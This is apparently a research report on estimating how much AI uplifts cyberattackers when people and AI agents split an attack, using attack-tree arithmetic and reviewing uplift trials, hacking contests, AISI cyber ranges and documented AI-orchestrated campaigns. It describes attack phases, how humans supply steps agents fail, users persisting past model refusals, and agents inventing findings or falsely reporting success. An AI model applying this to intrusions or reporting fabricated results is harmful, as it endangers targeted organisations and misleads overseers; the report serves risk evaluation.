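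Both rules treat a person's success rate at a step as fixed. In *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, Pieters and Davarynejad criticise existing attack tree methods because putting more resources into a step doesn't increase its probability of success, which they consider counterintuitive. They propose a framework based on the strength of the defences at each step. The problem matters for hybrid trees because the AI frees up the person's time. Operator A can skip three of the leaves and spend longer on the fourth. If this raised the rate at the local step from 0.6 to 0.8, the team would succeed 52% of the time. Advice from the AI might have a similar effect. Losses at handover lower the team's success rate, so leaf-wise substitution is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a team can do.

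### What attack tree theory supplies

The parts of this model come from older work on attack trees. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, asked when an analyst may calculate a value node by node instead of listing every attack in the tree. Their main condition is that the rule for AND nodes distributes over the rule for OR nodes:

x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)

The cost of the cheapest attack meets the condition. If x costs $10, y $20 and z $30, both sides come to $30. Whether an attack is possible and the minimum skill it requires also meet the condition. The cost of defending against every attack fails it, because the defender needs only the cheapest defence against any one leaf of each attack but has to add up these costs over all the attacks.

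A team can be modelled by replacing each leaf of the four-leaf tree with an OR node that has two leaves, "the AI does it" and "the person does it". The new tree has eight leaves and 16 minimal attack sets, each of which is one way of dividing the work. An OR node takes the larger of its children's probabilities, and an AND node multiplies them. These rules meet Mauw and Oostdijk's condition, so choosing the better team member for each step gives the best of all 16 divisions. This is no longer guaranteed if handovers make success less likely, because the best choice for one step then depends on who does the next.

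The OR rule for independent attempts does not meet the condition, so the tree with the detour gave 46.7% when calculated node by node and 50.8% when calculated route by route. If a tree has no shared leaves and its steps are independent, the node-by-node answer is correct.

An ordinary attack tree contains every attack the analyst can think of, so an analysis of the whole tree assumes an attacker who can carry out all of them. Lenin and colleagues add a profile of the attacker's budget, skill level and available time, and they mark each leaf with its cost, difficulty and minimum time. The profile rules out leaves, and sometimes whole branches, that are beyond this attacker. With a profile for each operator tier, an assessor could work out H for that tier.

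The AI doesn't fit such a profile so easily. As a possible next step, Lenin and colleagues suggest a formula for the success rate at a leaf, where β is the attacker's skill and δ the difficulty of the step:

p = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

The attacker succeeds half the time when skill equals difficulty, and more often when skill is greater. But each attacker has only one skill value and each leaf only one difficulty value, so the leaves have the same order of difficulty for every attacker. In the four-leaf tree, the local step is the hardest for the AI and the easiest for operator A, so no choice of values reproduces both sets of success rates. An assessor would need several kinds of skill in each profile, or a separate list of success rates for each team member.

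Describing attackers and systems separately is still useful. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues point out in *TRESPASS* that the usual estimates mix the two, since the time a step takes depends on both the attacker's skill and the system's strength. They add that analysts have to update these estimates when the threats change. When a developer releases a new AI model, the assessor should need to replace only the AI's column in the table, not the operators'.

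The closest match for the division of work is *Optimal Scheduling of Agents in ADTrees* by Arias, Olarte and colleagues (2023). They assign the leaves of a tree to several agents and look for the fastest schedule with the fewest agents. In their running example, thieves have to deal with a gatekeeper (60 minutes) and a door (120 minutes), then steal the treasure (2 minutes) and escape (3 minutes). One thief would need 185 minutes, but two would need only 125 because one can deal with the gatekeeper while the other works on the door. A third thief would not shorten the robbery.

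All of these agents have the same abilities, so the number of agents changes how long an attack takes but not whether it is feasible. This holds for the thieves but not for the employee and the AI, because neither can steal the data alone. Arias and colleagues also assume that communication between agents has no overhead. They mention that an analyst could specify agents trained only for certain tasks. With that extension, an analyst could use their approach to search for the fastest way to divide an attack between a person and an AI.

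Such a calculation would also have to account for the order of the steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds a second kind of AND node for steps that must follow one another, so the analyst can apply a different rule to them. Consecutive steps take the sum of their times, while parallel steps take as long as the slowest one. Operator C's 80 hours is the sum of the four steps' times, but if four people could each do one step at the same time, the attack would take 40 hours.

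None of these papers is about uplift from AI, and nobody seems to have adapted them to it since. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses AI agents to generate attack trees. It records each step's title, description, category and place in the tree, but not who carries it out. Murray and colleagues do model uplift, but they ask for estimates of how much AI changes each risk factor, given evidence such as benchmark results, rather than scoring the person and the AI separately. Such estimates can account for coaching and friction, which leaf-wise substitution ignores, but whoever makes them has to guess how the attacker and the AI would divide the work.

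## Which steps people can take over, and what handing over costs

Leaf-wise substitution helps a team only if the person can do the AI-weak leaf. Almost anyone can make a payment, but few people can find a new weakness in an industrial control system. AI-weak leaves fall into roughly four groups by who can do them, and most of the answers change with the operator tier:

| Who can do the step | Examples | OC1, amateur | OC3, crime syndicate | OC5, top state operation |
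| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost anyone | choosing a target, making a payment, restarting a stuck process | yes | yes | yes |
| Anyone with money or contacts | buying access to a network, hiring help | only if it costs less than $1,000 | usually | yes |
| Trained specialists | finding a new weakness in unusual equipment | rarely | if a member has the skill or the group can hire someone | yes |
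| Nobody at the required speed | responding to defenders within a second, on thousands of machines | no | no | no, unless other software can do it |

If the AI is weak at only one leaf of the attack tree and almost anyone can do that step, the AI's weakness gives no protection. The original inability argument holds for people as well as for the AI if every route includes the step and nobody can do it fast enough.

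The two groups in between are harder to judge. A service that costs $5,000 is too expensive for an amateur (OC1) operation but affordable at OC2. If the price falls to $500, OC1 operations can afford it too, which weakens the developer's safety argument even though the model hasn't changed. A step's group can also depend on the attacker, as the local step's does on whether the attacker is an employee or an outsider.

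Some steps are harder than they look. Restarting a stuck process takes no skill, but someone has to notice that the AI is stuck. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants with access to an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. On the harder challenges, participants with little expertise tended to give the AI too little context and then keep refining an approach that couldn't work. An expert who reviewed some of the logs saw autonomous AI agents get stuck in the same way. The restart leaf therefore belongs in the "almost anyone" group only if the person can tell that the AI is getting nowhere.

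### Hard for the AI or costly for people

A step that is hard for an AI can be cheap for a person, and the reverse. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's network, with its permission. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that was accessible through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, struggled with the interface and missed it. But on an older server, whose web page modern browsers refused to load, the professionals gave up and ARTEMIS succeeded by using text commands. (Lin and colleagues expect AI to get better at graphical interfaces, so that particular gap may not last.)

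Tang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. About 92% of the agent configurations they tested solved one logic challenge that only 44% of human teams solved. The human teams did better at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

Uplift is largest when the AI does the steps that take people longest and people do the steps that are hard for the AI. Operator C, the expert from the earlier example, cut an 80-hour attack to eight hours by supervising the AI and doing only the local step, the one leaf of four at which the AI failed. If the AI instead failed only at the 40-hour step of raising access rights, the attack would take 43 hours with the same supervision, and operator C would be less than twice as fast as without the AI.

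### Where attackers spend their effort

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify which parts of an attack require a lot of time, money or rare skill. They argue that the main risk from advanced AI in this area is a sharp drop in those requirements.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on incident data from Mandiant, Google's security firm. It selects seven types of attack that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks that use previously unknown weaknesses. It divides each type into the seven phases of the Cyberattack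 Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looks for bottlenecks. For attacks on unknown weaknesses, these include finding the weakness, keeping it secret and choosing targets. A missing AI skill would matter much more for finding a weakness than for choosing targets, because many more people can choose a target.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the bottlenecks by asking ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated what it would cost a Google security expert of median skill to repeat each phase without AI. They gave ranges for working days and direct expenses, and the researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year. Two experts assessed seven of the attacks, and one expert assessed each of the other six, with anonymous feedback from a second. A phase counted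 as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Phase | n | Average share of resources | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (for example, taking data) | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness) | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
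| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Here n is apparently the number of attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. The shares can't be averages over only those attacks, since four of the shares are below the 10% cut-off. They add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. The $525,000 comes mostly from SolarWinds. Without SolarWinds, that phase averages $16,500 and 11% of resources.

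These figures are rough because they come from ten people at one company, and because repeating a known attack from a detailed description is probably easier than inventing it. They also describe only one kind of operator. An amateur could not prepare the tools for Stuxnet at all, so for an amateur that phase is a missing skill rather than a cost.

Still, they show roughly how much it matters which step the AI can't do. Suppose an attack has these average shares and the AI's work is free. If the AI does everything except weaponization, the attacker still pays 36% of the original cost, so the same money buys about 2.8 times as many attacks. If the AI does everything except installation, the attacker pays about 3%, and the same money buys about 31 times as many.

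Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but that result is now far out of date. The cost estimates should last longer because they describe work without AI.

In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skills, argues that evaluators have paid too much attention to whether a model can complete an intrusion alone. It thinks a model that speeds up the steps that need experts changes the economics of an attack even if a person directs the whole operation. This claim rests more on argument than on measurement, but the arithmetic above suggests the same conclusion.

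### Human time as a limit on volume

Once the AI's steps are fast and cheap, the human work on each target limits how many targets the attackers can reach. If N people each have T hours, and each target needs h hours of human work, they can attack at most

N × T / h

targets. With eight hours of human work per target, operator C can attack five organisations in a 40-hour week. A much faster AI would not raise that number unless it also needed less supervision. But if the only human work is a two-minute decision, one person can get through 1,200 targets a week.

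The attackers can easily raise N if almost anyone can do the human step. A crime syndicate could hire 50 people to make payments, but it would struggle to find 50 specialists in industrial equipment. Irregular calls the usual shortage of skilled people "attacker scarcity". Its example is a 50-person software company, which is fairly safe from expert intruders because they have more valuable targets. If the AI takes over the expert steps and leaves people only the easy ones, the company loses much of that protection.

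The limit applies only to work that people must repeat for every target. An attacker can choose the targets for a whole campaign at once, and a specialist can sometimes build a tool that others reuse. If one specialist's work is reusable, an AI-weak leaf that only specialists can do may hardly reduce the volume of attacks.

The cost of running the AI may also matter. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version that scored higher cost $59 and so saved almost nothing per hour. The main advantage of ARTEMIS was probably that it could work on several things at once. It ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never got back to it.

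### Checking as an extra leaf

Leaf-wise substitution uses the AI's success rate at a step, as measured in a test. In most tests, the evaluator knows the right answer and can recognise a success. A real attacker doesn't know the answer, so if the AI reports several weaknesses and only some exist, someone has to find out which.

Checking the AI's results can take a lot of work. The two versions of ARTEMIS each reported 11 findings, with nine valid for one version and six for the other. Eight of the ten professionals reported nothing invalid. If checking a finding takes an hour, the attacker spends 1.2 hours checking per valid finding with the better version and 1.8 hours with the other. For steps like these, checking belongs in the tree as an extra leaf, joined to the AI's step by an AND node. If operator A recognises a good result 90% of the time at each of the AI's three leaves, the team's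 success rate falls from 38.9% to 28.3%. Checking time also counts towards h, so it lowers the limit on volume.

The skill needed to check a step's result also varies. Anyone can open a stolen file and see whether it contains the right records. ARTEMIS sometimes reported that it had logged in when the system had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed. Other checks take nearly as much skill as the step itself. An amateur who can't tell an AI's successes from its failures may be unable to use it for such a step, even if it does the step well. Anthropic reported that even in a 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' AI sometimes made up findings.

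People also skip checks. Most participants in Tang and colleagues' contest said beforehand that they preferred to understand the AI's commands before running them. But during the contest, the median participant took 23 seconds to run a suggestion and send back the output, and participants overall rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. A wrong command does little harm in a contest, but it might set off an alarm on a defended network.

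Other people can't use what the AI gives them. Participants found the assistant's answers clear but often incomplete or hard to act on, and Tang and colleagues suspect that some participants couldn't carry out the solutions. Those with more experience of using AI succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. An operator profile that lists only security skills would miss this difference, although the difference may matter less with agents that run their own commands.

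### Steps that two can do and neither can do alone

Leaf-wise substitution can also underestimate how often a team succeeds. Suppose a leaf consists of noticing a weakness and then exploiting it. The person notices the weakness 80% of the time but can exploit it only 12.5% of the time, and the AI's rates are the reverse. Each succeeds at the leaf 10% of the time alone, so the rule gives the team 10%. But if the person looks for the weakness and the AI tries to exploit it, they succeed 64% of the time. The rule gives the right answer once the analyst splits the leaf in two, so part of the problem is that the tree isn't detailed enough.

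A follow-up test by Lin and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They took four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had struggled to recognise the weaknesses rather than to do the technical work. However, they already knew the answers when they wrote the hints, while a real attacker would often have only a suspicion.

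The AI can also raise the person's own success rate by coaching them. One of Tang and colleagues' participants, who had no experience in any of the contest's subjects, kept asking the AI for explanations, used what they learned in later questions, and came second among the complete beginners. They said they could not have solved several of the challenges without the AI. This is only one person's account. Across all participants, 64% of those with little security expertise but a lot of AI experience reached at least an intermediate score, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. The groups were small and participants rated their own expertise, so the beginners with AI experience may also have differed in other ways.

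### What handovers do to operator A's attack

In operator A's attack, the work passes between the AI and the person twice, before and after the local step. A handover can fail because the person doesn't understand what the AI has done, the AI doesn't get the information it needs, or the access the AI gained expires before the person is ready.

If each handover works 80% of the time, the team's success rate is

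0.389 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.249

The team then succeeds 24.9% of the time instead of 38.9%, still far above 3.2% for the AI alone and 0.9% for operator A alone. The team does worse than the AI alone only if each handover works less than about 29% of the time. If the team can retry each failed handover once, 96% of handovers work and the team succeeds 35.8% of the time.

The more handovers a team needs, the more reliable each one has to be. Without handover losses, the team succeeds 12 times as often as the AI alone, so with k handovers, each has to work more than 12^(−1/k) of the time for the team to do better than the AI. That is 54% for four handovers and 78% for ten. The threshold also depends on how the steps are related. If they are fully dependent, operator A alone succeeds 10% of the time, which is more often than the AI, so the team has to beat operator A instead. With two handovers, each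 then has to work at least 41% of the time.

Attackers can avoid a handover by leaving a step with the weaker team member. After the local step, operator A could take the data instead of handing over to the AI, but operator A's success rate is 0.3 and the AI's is 0.9. Skipping the handover is therefore better only if handovers work less than a third of the time.

For operator C, who gained only speed from the AI, two handovers that each succeed 80% of the time lower the success rate per attempt from 58% to 37%. But the added speed allows ten times as many attempts in 80 hours, so expected successes rise from 0.6 to 3.7. An expert who can tolerate failed attempts may accept the lower success rate, as long as the failures don't alert future targets.

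### Do human-AI teams beat their better member?

The 80% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured handovers in attacks separately. There is much more evidence on whether teams of people and AI do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

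On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is roughly the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. So people usually gained from having the AI, but when the AI was better than the person, leaving the person out would often have worked better still.

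When people working alone were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. In another, which used pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

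Most of this research is about joint decisions. In 336 of the 370 comparisons, the task was to choose an option or give a number, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That differs greatly from an attack in which the AI does three steps and a person does the fourth. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this is very weak evidence. In one of them, an AI system classified the images on which it expected to be more accurate than a person, and passed the rest to people. The team reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. This arrangement is close to leaf-wise substitution, with the AI assigning the work.

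Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. In 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI did different subtasks (p = 0.031), but the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this one as a hypothesis for future experiments. Their checks of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers per stage.

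Tang and colleagues' contest compares human teams with agents more directly. The best autonomous agent, using one of the models available to the participants, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have come second among the human teams. Most teams with access to the AI therefore scored lower than the AI did alone. But the agent also had better tools than the participants' assistant, so the gap may not be due only to the people.

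These findings are a good reason not to assume that a team will perform each step as well as its better member. A person who insists on reviewing or redoing the AI's three strong leaves may well lower the success rate. The findings are much weaker evidence that a person can't help when the AI nearly always fails at one step of an attack. The AI alone rarely completes such an attack, so it is easy to outperform, and Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that one member cannot do alone at all. Uplift also depends on the comparison with the person alone, which clearly favored the team in both analyses. To test the hybrid attack tree itself, researchers need tasks that include a step the AI fails, and people who can do that step.

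## What experiments with people and AI agents have measured

No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this, but several have measured parts of what a person and an AI can do together. The trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and published in May 2026 has the soundest design. RAND randomly chose which half of the 157 participants could use AI, so the two halves should have been about equally skilled at the start.

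### RAND's trial with chatbots

The participants were novices or people with a technical background, and they had eight hours to work on three attack chains. Each chain was a series of questions that led through an attack from start to finish. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out any suggestions themselves.

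Most of RAND's estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

In a trial of this size, a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that there is no uplift. Suppose half of the participants were novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would be about −2 to +38 points, which includes zero. A difference in points also doesn't determine U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. An 18-point rise gives a U of 10 if the rate without AI is 2%, but only 1.3 if it is 60%.

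Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, and thinks AI gave participants some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A gain at the first step can easily be too small to see in the result for the whole chain. A novice who succeeds 40% of the time at the first of four steps and 10% of the time at each of the others would complete the chain 0.04% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate at the first step, this rises to 0.08%, and a trial of 157 people would almost certainly have no completions in either group. But if an accomplice could do each of the other three steps 90% of the time, the same help would raise the pair's success rate from 29% to 58%.

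Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Because these figures exclude people who didn't finish, the groups with and without AI may differ in skill despite randomisation. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, and finished slowly, the true speedup for novices would be greater than 2.2 times.

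The models in the trial also had their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Refusals may affect beginners most. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of refusals occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience. An inability argument has to hold even when models don't refuse, so RAND's result probably underestimates the relevant uplift.

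### The same challenges with an agent

In a second study, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. With Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total, which even an amateur (OC1) operation could easily afford.

The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. Apart from writing them, the person only had to work around processes that had stopped responding. Recording only that "the AI cannot finish without human help" would be accurate but would give an assessor almost no information about the risk, because the help required no security expertise.

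Both the models and the way people used them changed between the studies. With a chatbot, nearly every command is a handover, because the person has to run it and report the result. Claude Code removes most of these handovers, so better models may account for only part of the improvement.

In the second study, RAND's researchers used Claude Code themselves, and no novices took part. The researchers already knew the challenges and could probably recognise a stuck process more easily than a beginner. They think anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible, but they are inferring this from their own use of it.

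One model also used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system. This saved time and money, but the second model did not have to do every step itself. In a test meant to measure each leaf of an attack tree, the evaluator would have to reset the system between attempts. The episode also shows that one attacker can continue from what another has left behind without any conversation between them.

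The targets had no active defenders to notice a failed attempt or cut off access while a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include such defenders.

### What people added in three hacking contests

In a 2025 contest with 16 challenges, teams could choose how much to leave to the AI. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, compared the 22 teams that submitted at least one valid solution:

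| How the team worked | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range | Success at reverse engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People directed a model in conversation | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 | 12% |
| An agent made all decisions during the attempt | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 | 0% |
| Hybrid, with people stepping in selectively | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 | 44% |

The reverse engineering column seems to match the hybrid attack tree's prediction that people can help agents through problems the agents can't solve, but it is based on few results. The 0% comes from two teams and three challenges, and the 44% from four successes out of nine. On web challenges, the agents did better than the hybrid teams, 50% to 33%. The teams also chose how to work, and Xi and colleagues warn that those who built agents probably had more experience and engineering skill, so they advise against attributing the difference to autonomy.

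The labels also say little about what people contributed. In 29 of 48 conversations from the first group, the model led and the person mostly asked for the next step or the whole solution. (A language model did this sorting, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 conversations they checked.)

Xi and colleagues excluded some of the attempts that would be most useful for assessing uplift. In one example, a person told a supposedly autonomous agent which weaknesses to use, and the agent carried on from there. The researchers treated such attempts as invalid even if they ended with the right answer, because nobody could tell which steps the agent would have found by itself. That rule is sensible in a contest for autonomous agents, but someone assessing uplift wants to see attempts in which a person supplies a step and the agent then finishes the attack.

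Tang and colleagues report a small test of this kind. The best agent in their contest had failed five of the 17 challenges. Its developers tried those five again, watching the agent and stepping in at critical points. They solved two, which would have moved the agent from second place to first. In one of the two, someone experienced in reverse engineering steered the agent away from running a program that could not run in its environment, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested inspecting more of the code, while the agent did the rest of the work.

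The two challenges were worth 800 points together, so by the contest's scoring one was easy and the other was of medium difficulty. There was also no comparison group. The agent had already tried each challenge up to three times, but it might have solved one of them on another attempt without help. The agent's developers know its weaknesses much better than most users would.

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, reports a larger comparison. In a 72-hour contest in November 2025, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without AI. Among teams that solved at least one of the 36 challenges, those with AI solved 27% and those without solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

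For all active teams, Hack The Box gives a ratio of 3.2. This is the average of the ratios for each challenge, so challenges that few human teams solved get a lot of weight. Suppose there are only two challenges, and teams with AI solve them 60% and 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 50% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1. But the teams with AI solve 32.5% of challenges overall and the human teams solve 25.5%, so the ratio of the averages is only 1.3.

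Among better teams, AI's advantage in solving challenges shrank, from 3.2 for all teams to 1.69 for the top 5%, while its advantage in speed grew, from 1.4 times for all teams that solved a challenge to 4.1 times for the top 5%. This fits the earlier examples, in which operator A mainly gains a better chance of success and the expert, operator C, mainly saves time. The best team had no AI and solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32. However, there were eight times as many teams without AI, so one of them was more likely to be exceptional.

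Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison but describes no random assignment, so the teams with AI may have been better or more motivated from the start. The company also sells the kind of training it recommends, so it has an interest in the result.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams in the same data. In Hack The Box's own figures, teams with AI were faster on average, and their advantage in solving challenges was largest when the weaker teams were included. These figures don't show that AI slowed the weaker teams down, though some may still have lost time using it, which an average would hide. Hack The Box's stated concern is that beginners can't check the AI's output and may solve more challenges without learning much.

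### A 32-step attack that stops halfway

Contest challenges mostly test one skill at a time. To test longer operations, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly completed an average of 16 steps. That is a failure for an autonomous attacker, but what a person would have to add to finish the attack depends on why the model stopped.

Suppose that the model has to do the steps in order and that a run ends at the first failure. At least three patterns would give an average of 16 steps:

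| Pattern | AI alone finishes | AI finishes if a person can do one failed step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It always fails at step 17 but could do all the others | 0% | 100% |
| It has a 4.7% chance of failing at each step | 22% | 56% |
| It can't do any step from 17 onward | 0% | 0% |

The second row assumes that failures are independent and that the person always succeeds. If the person can step in twice, the 56% rises to 81%. A developer who reports only the average of 16 can't tell anyone which row applies, even though the first row describes a dangerous team and the last a harmless one.

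The skill the person needs also depends on why the model stops. According to TechInformed, the failures described in the International AI Safety Report 2026 include losing track of the state of an operation and not recovering from simple errors. If a model stops for one of these reasons, the second row is probably the closest match, and the person may only need to notice the problem and redirect the model. If it stops because it lacks a particular technique, the person needs specialist knowledge.

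A run can also end because the model has used up its budget of tokens (small pieces of text that it reads or writes), which more money would extend. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its range experiments and expects that recent models would get further with more.

The newest models in AISI's tests now sometimes complete an entire range. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

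These rates are imprecise because each is based on only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%, and for three out of ten from about 11% to 60%. If a model's true success rate is 60% and its failures are independent, someone who restarts it after a failure would succeed within two attempts 84% of the time. Neither range had defenders, and on such a network a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker.

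Both ranges start after someone has gained access to the network. The evaluator has therefore supplied the entry leaf of the four-leaf tree, so even a full completion does not show that the AI can do the whole attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes test networks in which the AI starts outside the network and must find exposed systems and gain a foothold before it can spread to other machines. It concludes that current AI systems can make progress at several stages but are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers. This doesn't contradict AISI's results, because the two evaluations test different parts of an attack.

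Partial completion also remains important because many attackers will not have the best model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable downloadable model in AISI's cyber tests. AISI found that it performed about as well on the longer ranges as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't reliably enforce refusals or watch for misuse. What a person could add to a model like this therefore matters in practice, even after more restricted models have finished the range.

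### A test with four arms

To isolate the effect of the missing step, an evaluator has to compare four conditions on the same attack. The existing experiments cover them only in part:

| Source | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | AI with the missing step supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sperisen and colleagues | no | almost | no | no |
| Xi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | excluded as invalid |
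| Hack The Box | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tang and colleagues | not separately | yes | yes | five challenges, no comparison group |
| AISI | no | yes, after entry | no | no |

In the last condition, the evaluator does the AI-weak leaf and leaves everything else to the AI. With the success rates from the example of operator A, the four results would be:

- **AI alone:** 3.2%
- **Operator A alone:** 0.9%
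- **AI with the local step supplied:** 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64.8%
- **Operator A with the AI:** 64.8% × 0.6 = 38.9%, if each does the steps they are better at

The rise from 3.2% to 64.8% is a measure of how much the missing step holds the AI back, and the rise from 0.9% to 38.9% is the uplift to operator A. The 38.9% is a prediction, which the evaluator would compare with real teams' success rate. If real teams succeed 25% of the time, they are losing more than a third of the expected successes, perhaps at handovers. If they do better than 38.9%, the AI may be coaching operators through the local step, or operators may be correcting the AI's mistakes on other steps.

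The evaluator has to score each leaf separately to find out which. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* already structures its scenarios as attack trees, with each step's preconditions and dependencies, because models that do well on separate tasks often fail when they have to combine them in sequence. For the four-arm test, the evaluator would also need saved copies of the test network, each with the earlier steps already done. Otherwise a model that always fails at the third leaf never gets to try the fourth. The records should show who did each step and where the work changed hands, as Xi and colleagues required of hybrid teams.

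The AI working alone should get the same budget and number of restarts as the AI that receives help. Otherwise, the benefit of an extra attempt could be mistaken for the effect of human skill. The evaluator should also supply only the result of the missing step, because a hint about what to do next would supply part of another leaf.

Evaluators should recruit participants from several operator tiers and test their skills directly, because a label like "novice" can be misleading. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one novice who used an AI agent framework on hacking challenges and compared her with 29 people who had attempted the same challenges. She had never hacked before, but she was a computer science student with about six years of experience operating and engineering systems.

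A trial needs far fewer participants if they can do the missing step. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 38%, a trial needs about 96 people in each group. Three tiers with two groups each would take 576 people, nearly four times as many as RAND had. But for a rise as large as operator A's, from 0.9% to 38.9%, about 20 people in each group would be enough. It may therefore be cheaper to recruit a few people who can do the missing step than many whose skills are unknown.

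RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its results were out of date by April. To keep results current, an evaluator could rerun the two conditions that involve no participants whenever a new model comes out, reuse the operators' unaided success rates, and run new team trials only occasionally.

Adding defenders would make the test more realistic but much harder to run. Sperisen and colleagues note that the result then depends on the defenders' skill, so every condition would have to face defenders of similar ability. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Active defences matter especially when testing teams, because if the AI waits an hour for a person to do the local step, defenders have that time to find it.

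## How people and AI divided the work in documented attacks

Real attacks have no control group, but they involve live targets and attackers who decided for themselves what to leave to the AI. Companies have described a few in enough detail to show who did which step. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a campaign against a widely used make of firewall. Two later cases, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

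| Case | Steps people did | Steps the AI did | Steps neither managed |
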